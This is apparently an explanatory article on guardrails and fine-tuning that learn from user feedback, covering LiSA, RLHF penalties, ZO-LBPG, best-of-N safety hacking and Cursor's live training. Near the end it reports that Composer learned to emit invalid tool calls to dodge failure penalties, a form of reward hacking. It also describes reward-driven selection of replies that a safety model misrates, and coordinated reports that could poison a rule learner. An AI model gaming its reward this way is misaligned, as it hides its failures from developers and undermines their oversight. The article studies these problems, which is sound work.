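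The second rule is too broad if compliance staff accept that sentence for a lost phone but not for a burnt-down house. LiSA looks for such conflicts by grouping similar reported cases and selecting the groups that contain both labels. For each one, it fills in a template to make narrower "local" rules that name the features separating the two kinds of case. In one example from the paper, mentioning that a friend had attended a public lecture was acceptable unless the event belonged to a fringe group with radical beliefs.

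When a new draft arrives, LiSA retrieves up to two general rules and two local rules on similar subjects. It drops any general rule that fails an evidence test and gives the rest to the guardrail model, which decides whether each one applies before it allows or refuses the draft. If no rules remain, the base filter decides alone. This fallback protects less than a conservative bandit's baseline, because a bad rule can overturn a decision the base filter would have got right, and nothing limits how often that happens.

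### How much evidence a rule needs

A general rule starts with s supporting reports, whose labels match its recommendation, and c contradicting ones. LiSA treats the rule's accuracy on future cases as unknown and describes it by the same kind of beta distribution that Thompson sampling uses for success rates. Its confidence in the rule is

the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c),

the value that the true accuracy has only a 5% chance of falling below. By default, LiSA uses the rule only if this value is at least 0.55.

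When a rule has no contradictions, the quantile is 0.05^(1/(s+1)). This is 0.22 with one supporting case, 0.549 with four, 0.61 with five and 0.87 with twenty, so the rule needs five supporting cases to pass. A rule with one contradiction needs seven. Observed accuracy, s/(s + c), would be 1 for an uncontradicted rule whether it had one supporting case or twenty.

Five cases are enough because the beta quantile rises quickly when all the evidence points one way. A Hoeffding bound, the type behind the upper-confidence rule, would need eight uncontradicted cases to reach 0.55 and 600 to reach 0.95. The beta quantile reaches 0.95 after 58.

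The formal guarantee at the default setting is weak. Kim and colleagues prove that a rule that passes has an expected error rate of at most (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. For a rule with five supporting cases and no contradictions, the beta distribution gives a lower expected error rate of about 14%. Both figures assume the counted cases are a fair sample of the cases in which LiSA will use the rule. Kim and colleagues describe their results as support for individual components and claim no guarantee for the whole system.

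LiSA's method of counting cases makes that assumption doubtful. It gives the offline model all of a day's reports together, then credits each resulting rule with every report whose label matches. If eight customers report wrongful refusals on the same day, seven about phones and one about the burst-pipe clause, a rule that allows describing the clause starts with eight supporting cases and passes immediately, although only one of them is about burst pipes.

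LiSA also adds up the counts when it merges similar rules, so it can count the same report more than once. One rule in the paper's examples has 170 supporting cases and two contradictions. Each simulated run contained at most 500 cases, and users reported only the mistakes. A constant 18% error rate would have produced about 90 reports, which suggests that the 170 include repeats.

Once a rule is in use, the bias reverses. Nobody files a report when the guardrail follows the rule and is right, so the rule gains no support, but a report that it was wrong counts as a contradiction. A rule that has just passed with five supporting cases fails after one contradiction, because its confidence falls to 0.48. LiSA therefore quickly withdraws a new rule if someone reports the mistake.

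### Simulated deployments

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of cases with known answers. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ cover privacy decisions that depend on context, and AgentHarm covers harmful requests to AI agents. In the privacy tests, the guardrail judged 50 cases a day for ten days. AgentHarm had fewer cases, so it judged 60 a day for five days. After each day, the simulation reported every mistake, LiSA updated its rules, and the researchers tested it on cases that it never learned from. They used two small models as guardrails, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, and repeated the runs with five random seeds.

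LiSA outperformed three other methods that learned from the same reports, on all three benchmarks and with both guardrail models. AGrail keeps a checklist, Synapse retrieves similar past cases, and ReasoningBank writes general rules but has no local rules or evidence test. The original ReasoningBank also learns from successes, which this simulation did not provide.

The table gives final macro-F1 scores for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, averaged over the benchmarks. For each label, F1 combines how many of the cases the guardrail finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label. Macro-F1 is the average of the two labels' scores, and a perfect score is 1. For the second and third columns, the researchers flipped each reported label with a probability of 10% or 20%.

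| Method | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Base filter, no learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

With general rules, one report can affect many later decisions, which helps when the report is right but is risky when it is mislabelled. ReasoningBank lost 0.079 when 20% of the labels were flipped. Synapse lost 0.028, because a wrong label there affects only cases that closely resemble the original.

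Local rules improved LiSA's score when labels were correct, and the evidence test helped much more when some labels were wrong. With correct labels, removing the local rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931. Removing the evidence test lowered it only to 0.959, but results varied about twice as much between runs. With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA scored 0.854 without the test, 0.883 with a test based on observed accuracy and 0.917 with the beta quantile. Without the test, LiSA had no advantage over ReasoningBank at that noise level.

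The quality of the rules matters about as much as that of the reports. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the rule writer lowered the score with correct labels to 0.915.

### What the simulated reports leave out

LiSA received far more reports in these tests than a deployer could expect. If the base filter gets about 18% of cases wrong, the first 50 cases produce about nine reports, enough for a rule to pass on the first evening. The insurer, with a violation rate of 0.1% and a reporting rate of 2%, would wait 25 months for five genuine reports of a breach, during which the assistant would commit about 250. LiSA at least leaves unreported decisions out of its counts rather than treating them as approved.

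The simulated noise is also milder than real noise. Every simulated report concerned a case the guardrail had decided wrongly, even when the report's label was flipped. If the guardrail wrongly allowed a case, the flipped label was "allow", which matched the decision being reported. The offline model receives both the decision and the label, so it could in principle identify such reports as errors. Real mistaken reports are usually complaints about correct decisions, and the simulation contained none of those.

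Several users can also make the same mistaken complaint. If the insurer receives five complaints a month and all of them object to the same acceptable phrase, LiSA could ban that phrase within a month. The evidence test protects against scattered errors, but shared misunderstandings look like strong evidence, and so do five coordinated reports from people who want a rule changed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong, and that norms may change over time.

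### Refusals are easier to notice than permissions

Customers notice immediately when the guardrail blocks their question, but they may be happy to receive an unauthorised promise and so not report it. Reports will therefore tend to show where the guardrail is too strict, and LiSA will recover more easily from a bad "refuse" rule than from a bad "allow" rule.

People dislike refusals even when the alternative is a wrong answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each with correct or false answers, and most participants also saw some refusals. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, unexplained refusals scored about 1.2. Adding a short reason raised this to 1.9 when two of the 18 answers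 were refusals, but made no significant difference when four were. The questions covered only general knowledge. Participants were also asked for every rating, so the experiment measures dissatisfaction but not how often people would complain.

The wording of refusals can also affect how users react. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of guardrails, users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to answers that complied in part. An insurer with a blunt guardrail could therefore receive more complaints, and so more apparent evidence for loosening its rules, than one that enforces the same norm politely.

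A model that learns from such complaints can become too permissive. The uncorrected complaints made the scoring model of Peng and colleagues worse at preferring proper refusals, but raised its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests from 72% to 97%. A deployer that checked only whether the model had stopped refusing harmless requests would have concluded that the model had improved.

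The same thing could happen with LiSA. Suppose that, among replies that hint at the outcome of a claim, the insurer's guardrail wrongly refuses 50 a month and wrongly allows another 50. A rule to allow all of them would be right in only half of these cases. If customers report 20% of the wrongful refusals and 1% of the wrongful permissions, LiSA receives ten reports in favour of the rule each month and one against it every two months. After the first month, LiSA's confidence in the rule is 0.76, or 0.66 if a contradicting report has already arrived, and the rule passes either way. After a year, with about 120 reports for the rule and six against, confidence has risen to 0.91, even though the rule is still right in only half of these cases.

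Local rules offer some protection here, because a single report of a wrongful permission can create a warning about similar cases. LiSA also lets a deployer set a higher threshold for "allow" rules than for "refuse" rules, but Kim and colleagues did not show that this reliably controls the balance between the two kinds of error. In this example, a threshold of 0.9 would delay the bad rule by less than a year. The insurer could instead count each report of a wrongful permission twenty times to offset the difference in reporting rates, but it would need to know those rates first.

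LiSA does not explore, so it never allows a doubtful reply just to test it. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) describes a remedy for apple tasting, which is to accept some rejected cases at random. This would reveal little about the replies the guardrail wrongly allows, because those already get through. To find them, someone has to examine replies that customers did not complain about.

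### Finding failures that nobody reported

Since April 2026, the security company Sangfor has run a guardrail that searches live traffic for some of its own failures. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the guardrail converts each conversation to an embedding and measures its average distance to the ten most similar training examples. It keeps conversations that are farther away than 99% of the training examples are from one another, then groups them by similarity. Once a group has at least 30 conversations, Sangfor's security staff decide whether it represents a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

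After staff confirm a threat, language models generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the system retrains the guardrail. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Training the guardrail on requests for help with gambling raised its F1 score on them from 52 to 99 out of 100. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the example-writing models handled poorly.

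Those results are more about repairing a known gap than discovering one. Ming and colleagues write that they learn of new harmful categories mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed the gambling requests. Sangfor collects new techniques for evading the guardrail from customer feedback, its own test attacks, research papers and security forums. The novelty search adds to these sources, and the main experiments measure the retrained guardrails, not how many unreported threats the search finds.

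Searching for unfamiliar topics would help the insurer with only some norms. It might reveal that customers had begun asking about a type of cover the insurer doesn't sell. But burst pipes are one of the most familiar topics in its traffic, and a promise to pay for one may differ from an acceptable reply by one word. Even if all ten breaches each month stood out as unusual and fell into one group, the group would take three months to reach 30 members.

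Sangfor keeps its human check partly because the check makes the system harder to poison with false evidence. LiSA has no such check, but the insurer could add one by having a compliance officer approve each new rule before it takes effect. The officer would have at most three rules a day to review.

Sampling traffic is a better way to find breaches on familiar topics. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. User reports miss much of the harm, partly because people don't report content they were looking for, and the number of confirmed reports correlates only weakly with how much violating content users see. Pinterest samples widely viewed and risky-looking content more heavily, then weights each item in the calculation to correct for its chance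 of selection.

A simplified version would suit the insurer. Suppose a model flags 500 of the month's 10,000 conversations as risky, and staff read 100 of those and 100 of the others. Each breach they find in the flagged group represents five conversations, and each one in the rest represents 95. If the flagged group contains all ten of the month's breaches, staff find two on average, compared with 0.2 in a purely random sample of 200. They would have the five examples that LiSA needs in about two and a half months instead of 25.

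Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. But when violations are rare, false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it counts are false. They therefore check the model's labels against human labels and can correct the estimate for the model's known error rates.

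Uber also checks traffic that nobody has complained about. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that compares each request and reply with a written list of what an agent may do. A stronger model judges unlabeled interactions without seeing the filter's decision. Reviewers then examine cases where the two disagree. They also examine a sample of cases where the two agree, because both models can make the same mistake. Pal and colleagues caution against treating the share of requests a guardrail blocks, or its rate of disagreement with another model, as its error rate.

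Uber's process also tests new rules more strictly than LiSA does. It evaluates each change on different examples from the ones that prompted it, whereas LiSA counts the reports that led to a rule as evidence for it. A new version first runs in "shadow mode", where its decisions on live traffic affect nobody, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. Pal and colleagues report that in production the filter wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows less than 2% of the interactions it should block.

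The judge model still needs a written boundary to compare each interaction with. If the insurer's list permits explanations and forbids promises, two models could easily disagree about whether "claims like yours usually go through" is an explanation or a promise. Their disagreement would send the sentence to a compliance officer before any customer complained, and she would have to decide a question the insurer had never settled.

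## Fine-tuning a language model without leaving the safe region

A guardrail or a router leaves the language model unchanged, so the insurer's assistant keeps drafting promises that something else has to catch. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that it drafts fewer of them. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on people's judgments of its replies. The model has to produce replies for people to judge, so it explores as it learns, and some of those replies may be harmful.

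### A whole reply as one action

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, treat RLHF as a bandit problem. The prompt is the context and the complete reply is the action. The language model is the policy, because it gives every possible reply a probability. Raters usually compare two replies instead of scoring one. The common Bradley–Terry model assumes that they prefer reply a to reply b with probability

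1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

so a reply whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons.

Developers start from a reference model that has already learned from good answers written by people, and they penalise the new model for drifting away from it. Training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new model's replies. It is zero if the two models behave identically. For a given reward r, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

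π_ref(a | x) · e^(r(x, a)/β).

This penalty discourages any change from the reference model, whether or not the change is harmful. Li and Yan cite a β of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Suppose the reference model promises coverage in one reply in 10,000, and that promises receive a reward of 0.8 and explanations 0.6. With β = 0.02, the advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a promise by e^10, or about 22,000, and the best policy promises coverage in 69% of replies. With β = 0.2, the rate stays below three in 10,000, but the model is just as slow to adopt a harmless phrase that customers like equally well.

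The reference model can also be a poor imitation of the people it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that an imitator can't rule out everything those people would never do, so it gives such actions some probability, which reinforcement learning can then amplify. Suppose the insurer's staff never promise coverage, but a model trained to imitate them does so once in 1,000 replies. A fine-tuned model that did the same would incur no penalty, although its divergence from the staff would be infinite. For an idealised imitator, Cohen and colleagues prove that the penalty is weakest in new situations and that more training data barely helps. They also fine-tuned the language model Mixtral and found that training exploited this weakness, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help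 when it is uncertain, but nobody yet has a practical version to test.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) adds that the penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward, meaning errors that are occasionally enormous.

To limit harm, a deployer needs to know how far a new model can diverge from a safe one. Users normally find this out by trial and error, according to *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method calculates it from labelled records of a safe policy's behaviour. It caps how many times likelier the new model can make any reply than the old one did, choosing the cap to keep expected harm within the user's limit. If the old model promised coverage once in 10,000 replies and the cap is 5, the new one can do so at most five times in 10,000. Like Safe-LUCB, the method needs a safe starting policy, and it controls only average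 harm.

### Exploring for reward alone

Recent work on online RLHF, in which a model collects new comparisons as it trains, mostly tries to learn from fewer of them. Li and Yan minimise regret in the penalised objective above. They show that an earlier optimistic method can waste comparisons. In their example, one reply has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0, and the earlier method may spend a very long time comparing the two bad replies. Their own method compares a reply from the latest policy with one from the policy before it. In a simplified setting without prompts, they prove regret of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T when β is small.

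*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that drafts 16 replies to each prompt. 100 small networks predict which reply in each pair a rater would prefer, and the system sends the rater the pair on which their predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched a conventional method that used 200,000. A larger model simulated the raters.

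Neither objective limits harm, so if customers compare pairs of replies, one of the two they read could breach the deployer's norms, as with conservative dueling bandits.

### Keeping every trial within the limit

Safe RLHF (2023) collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harm, trains a model to score each, and fine-tunes the language model to maximise helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the fine-tuned language model meets the threshold, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the same trade-off between helpfulness and harm to a frozen model as it generates replies.

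*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) presents a method that learns directly from the judgments, without scoring models. The method penalizes harm and adjusts the penalty during training, as PrimalDualBwK does for resource use, and it provably converges to the best policy within the limit. But the penalty increases only after a policy exceeds the limit, so the model may behave harmfully during training.

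Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that runs during training to stay within the limits. This includes the small variations that the learner tries in order to find out which way to move. Their method, ZO-LBPG, measures safety by a margin, which is a policy's average harmlessness minus the required minimum. It maximises

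average helpfulness + η · Σᵢ ln(marginᵢ),

with one margin for each norm. The logarithm acts as a barrier because it falls without limit as a margin approaches zero. In effect, the method gives harmlessness a weight of η/margin relative to helpfulness. With η = 0.05, the weight is 0.06 at a margin of 0.89, 0.29 at a margin of 0.17 and 5 at a margin of 0.01. The pressure to be safe therefore builds up before the policy reaches the limit.

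Each training step has four parts:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and evaluators judge whether each reply is harmless enough. The method converts the share of favourable answers into a score, averages the scores and subtracts an allowance for error to get a pessimistic margin.
2. For some of these prompts, it shifts the model's parameters slightly in a random direction and generates a second reply. Evaluators say which of the two replies is more helpful and which is more harmless.
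3. It combines these answers to estimate which change in the parameters would raise the barrier objective fastest.
4. It moves the parameters that way, but never so far that any norm could lose more than half of its pessimistic margin.

The pessimism matters because the margin is in the denominator of the weight. If the true margin is 0.10 but the learner estimates it as 0.20, it gives harmlessness half the weight it should. Subtracting an allowance from the estimate makes the learner more likely to err towards too much caution.

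The two replies in a pair share the same random numbers, so they are identical up to the first token on which the original and shifted models choose differently. Without shared random numbers, even two identical models would usually give different replies, and the evaluators' preference between them would be pure noise. The method divides each judged difference by the size of the shift, so a small shift would greatly magnify this noise. The method also draws a separate random direction for every pair. Earlier methods used one direction for a whole step, which gives a slope estimate that is right on average over many steps but can be badly wrong in any single step.

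Each step can use at most half the margin, so no single step can cross the limit. Repeated halving could still bring the margin close to zero, but the barrier's growing weight pushes the margin back up.

### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T steps, every updated policy keeps a margin of at least cη and every trial variation keeps a margin of at least cη/2. Here δ is the chance that one step's estimates are wrong by more than the allowance. The constant c depends on how easily the model can move away from a limit, and is at most 0.083 when there is one norm.

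The proof assumes a known safe start, as the safe linear methods do. It also assumes that the learner knows the exact curve relating a reply's harmlessness to the share of evaluators who approve of it, and that behaviour changes smoothly with the parameters. Finally, it assumes that whenever a policy is close to some of its limits, a small change can move it away from all of those limits at once. This last assumption could fail for an insurer with one norm against promising coverage and another against evasive answers.

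More norms also make the guarantee much weaker. With three norms, c is at most about 0.00001. The number of replies the proof needs in each step is proportional to 1/c⁴, so going from one norm to three multiplies that number by more than 10¹⁵.

To come within about ε of the best achievable helpfulness, the method needs on the order of

ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷

answers from evaluators, apart from logarithms, where d is the number of trainable parameters. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading term, ε⁻⁸, does not depend on d. But it is the larger of the two only when ε is below 1/d⁵, which is 0.00003 for eight parameters. At any practical accuracy the second term is larger, and doubling the number of parameters multiplies it by 32. With a million parameters, d⁵ is 10³⁰.

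### Two tests of the method

The first test used an artificial problem with six situations, three actions, 18 parameters and three harm limits. Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with the primal-dual method of Liu and colleagues, running each for 2,000 steps with ten random seeds. The low-noise setting used 64 simulated evaluators per question, and the high-noise setting used eight, along with smaller batches of replies. The last column shows how far the final policy's reward fell below the best achievable within the limits. This shortfall was 1.44 at the start.

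| Method and noise | Updated policies over a limit | Lowest margin | Final shortfall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG, low noise | 0% | +0.081 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG, high noise | 0% | +0.127 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual, low noise | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual, high noise | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0.18 |

ZO-LBPG's trial variations also stayed within the limits. This caution slowed learning, and the method closed only 60% of the initial gap with low noise and 35% with high noise. Doubling the number of pairs in the low-noise test reduced the shortfall to 0.48, so noisy feedback accounts for much of the slowdown. Paired samples barely helped the primal-dual method, which still exceeded a limit 64.1% of the time.

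The second test fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on a public set of safety-related prompts. The researchers froze the model and trained an added component with only eight parameters. They built this component by hand from examples of safe and unsafe replies and more and less helpful ones, because an ordinary construction barely affected helpfulness or harmlessness. They also chose a starting point with an average harmlessness comfortably above the required 2.25, by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 5.

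Over 300 steps, ZO-LBPG raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, also out of 5, and no updated policy had a negative estimated margin. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its updated policies exceeded the limit and its worst margin was −0.51. Training for helpfulness alone lowered the margin to about −0.9 within 60 steps.

ZO-LBPG's lowest estimated margin was +0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so that estimate alone can't rule out a violation. But it isn't alarming, because the margin settled near 0.17, and the lowest of several hundred noisy estimates would be close to zero even if the true margin stayed at 0.17.

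The theorem doesn't explain this result. With δ = 0.1 and 300 steps, 1 − Tδ is −29, which guarantees nothing. For 90% confidence over the whole run, the learner would need an allowance of about 4.4 standard errors instead of the 2.86 it used. By the paper's formulas, the proof also requires more than 10¹⁷ replies per step at these settings, even with the most favourable value of c, but the test used 1,024. The experiment therefore supports the barrier and the cautious steps, but not the guarantee.

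An insurer could also avoid the problem by keeping customers out of the training. The primal-dual method's policies within the limit averaged 2.86 for helpfulness, better than ZO-LBPG's 2.74. If only compliance staff see the replies, the insurer can train with the faster method and deploy only a version within the limit. The safety of each intermediate version still matters when customers supply the judgments, or when people inspect or deploy policies from the middle of training, as Chen and colleagues argue they may.

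### 157 million answers

The language-model test had one harm limit and 256 simulated evaluators for each question. In every step, the evaluators judged the harmlessness of 1,024 replies, then compared 512 pairs for helpfulness and again for harmlessness. That makes

1,024 × 256 + 2 × 512 × 256 = 524,288

yes-or-no answers per step, or 157,286,400 over 300 steps. The run adjusted eight parameters and raised helpfulness by 0.35 points.

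If each of the insurer's 10,000 monthly customers gave one answer, collecting this many answers would take about 1,300 years. At a minute per answer, staff would need 2.6 million hours. A deployer could use fewer evaluators per reply, but progress would be slower and the total would still be far more than a compliance department can supply.

In the simulation, evaluators also made their errors independently. Each answer was a separate random draw from the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to scores from two Beaver-7B models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. Real evaluators can share a misunderstanding, as the users who report to LiSA can, and asking 256 of them doesn't correct it.

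### An average can hide breaches

The limit in these tests applies to average harmlessness over all prompts, so good replies can make up for bad ones, as they can under a conservative bandit's limit. ZO-LBPG's final average was about 2.42. A model could reach that average with 90% of its replies scoring 2.67 and the other 10% scoring 0.17.

When a limit applies only to average harm, safe replies can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They took a model whose average harm was already below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer. When they instead penalised each unsafe reply and gave no credit for safe ones, the number of unsafe replies fell. Their method discourages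 unsafe replies but doesn't guarantee that none occur during training.

The insurer could score each reply only on whether it respects the norm and require an average of 0.999, as with the router, but the margin would then be hard to measure. If the model breaches the norm in 0.05% of replies, its margin is 0.0005. A learner using an allowance of 2.86 standard errors would need about 16,000 correctly labelled replies to confirm that this margin is positive, and that many again after each step.

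*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits how often fine-tuning makes safety worse. The method takes a set of prompts paired with safe answers and measures how much fine-tuning lowers each answer's log-probability. This drop may exceed τ for at most a share α of the examples. A limit on the average drop can't ensure this. For instance, if the log-probability drops by 2 on 5% of examples and doesn't change on the rest, the average drop is only 0.1.

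Counting the examples above a threshold gives training no gradient to follow, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp that is never below it. With their settings of τ = 0.1 and α = 5%, the average drop, counting improvements as zero, can't exceed 0.005. One example that drops by 1 therefore uses up the allowance for 200 examples, and improvements elsewhere can't offset it. At each step, the method makes the ordinary fine-tuning update if it meets the limit, and otherwise changes the update as little as needed to meet it.

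The researchers tested three language models on fine-tuning data in which half the examples were harmful. They measured how often a classifier flagged the models' replies to 700 harmful prompts. For Qwen-3.5-4B, ordinary fine-tuning to classify the tone of film reviews raised the share of flagged replies from 35.0% to 54.6%, while their method kept it at 34.0%. Their method reached 95.7% accuracy on the task, against 97.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was much larger on school mathematics, where their method reached 26.7% accuracy, against 63.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

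The method preserves the safety a model already has, even if that safety is poor. Llama-3.1-8B gave flagged replies to 78.6% of the harmful prompts before the film-review training and 77.6% after it. The calculation uses a small sample of examples at each step, so sampling noise can let the model exceed the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a buffer to reduce this risk. They also acknowledge that their limit applies to a fixed set of written answers, not to what the model generates. If an insurer supplied 5,000 approved replies about claims, up to 250 of them could still become noticeably less likely, and the limit wouldn't cover a new kind of promise.

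### Errors in the safety score

Since people can't supply millions of judgments, a deployer would probably use a model to score safety. Optimising for reward can then select replies that the model wrongly rates as safe. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this problem in a simple system that drafts N replies, removes those that fail a safety model and returns the remaining one with the highest reward.

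Suppose one in 1,000 of the drafts that pass the insurer's filter promises coverage, and the reward model ranks promises above every explanation because customers like them. A system that generates one passing draft returns a promise 0.1% of the time. Returning the highest-ranked of 100 passing drafts raises this to 9.5%, and using 1,000 drafts raises it to 63%, even though the filter is equally accurate in all three cases.

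Wachi and colleagues tested the effect on 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. Llama Guard filtered the drafts, and a separate classifier judged whether the selected replies were unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one draft to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%, although the drafts and the filter were the same. Beaver was more likely than Skywork to rank an unsafe draft first among those that passed the filter.

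Their theory covers selection among independently generated drafts, not training, but the formula for the best fine-tuned policy suggests a similar danger. If a promise's reward is 0.2 higher than an explanation's and the safety score doesn't mark the promise as harmful, training with β = 0.02 multiplies the odds of the promise over the explanation by about 22,000. ZO-LBPG wouldn't prevent this if its evaluators also missed the harm, because the measured margin would stay positive.

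Wachi and colleagues show that limiting how strongly the system favours high-reward drafts also limits this amplification, however many drafts it generates. The limit can't remove unsafe drafts that have already passed, and with Skywork the limited version did slightly worse, returning unsafe replies 8.7% of the time. When the insurer's staff sample traffic for breaches, they could start with the passing drafts that have the highest rewards, since those are the most likely to reach a customer.

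## Training a language model on live user reactions

The ZO-LBPG test used 157 million simulated answers to adjust eight parameters. Tab, the autocomplete feature of the code editor Cursor, handles more than 400 million requests from real users every day. The company behind Cursor uses their reactions to retrain Tab while they work, and has also used this method on Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. (Cursor was renamed Grok Build in November 2026; see Bonifacic (2026), *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) Both products learn what developers like, which may differ from what their employers allow.

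### When to make a suggestion

Tab predicts what a developer will do next and shows the prediction if it is confident enough. The developer can accept it by pressing the Tab key or ignore it and carry on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

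0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The reward used in practice also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method, called a policy gradient, makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely and outputs that earned a low reward less likely. Its calculation is valid only for data from the current version of the model. The company therefore needs 1.5 to 2 hours before each further training step to release the new version to users and collect their reactions.

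The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accept them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accept roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement comes from leaving out suggestions developers would have rejected.

Tab has few of the insurer's feedback problems. Developers react within seconds, and ignoring a suggestion counts as rejecting it. A bad suggestion only briefly distracts them, and they can read it before it changes anything. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source reproduction that records a rejection if the user does not accept within ten seconds. The reproduction did not have enough real users, so a language model scored the suggestions instead. The average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, which is evidence that the training algorithm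 works but not that it can learn from people.

An insurer that wants to withhold any reply with more than a 0.1% chance of being a breach could use the same scheme, with a reward of 0.001 for an acceptable reply and −0.999 for a breach. But suppose customers report only 2% of breaches and the system scores the rest as acceptable. A reply that has probability b of being a breach then earns 0.001 − 0.02b on average, so the assistant learns to send replies with up to a 5% chance of being a breach.

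### New weights every five hours

Composer edits files and runs commands, so its mistakes can cost a developer more time than a bad suggestion from Tab. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains it on live use:

1. Developers work with the current version, and the system turns their reactions, spread over billions of tokens, into rewards.
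2. Training uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
3. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, which look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, the new version goes to users and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours. The company measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. Edits that stayed in the developer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a dissatisfaction rate of 10% would have fallen to about 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the original rates or any margins of error. The gains look modest but useful, and none of the three measures concerns an employer's rules.

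Live training needs a decent model to start with. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explains that people stop using a bad model and so give it no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure, adds that a model can try a simulated task 16 or 128 times, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A live request allows one attempt, and a failure reaches a user. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first.

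### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Live training twice taught Composer to avoid penalties instead of doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. The training system discarded any example with an invalid call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it was never penalized for those failures.

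Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a proper attempt earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a broken call. Discarded examples can't directly make broken calls more likely, because the training never uses them. Presumably, training made valid calls less likely on hard tasks, and some of that probability shifted to broken ones. The company fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If broken calls also earn −1, a proper attempt with any chance of success earns more on average.

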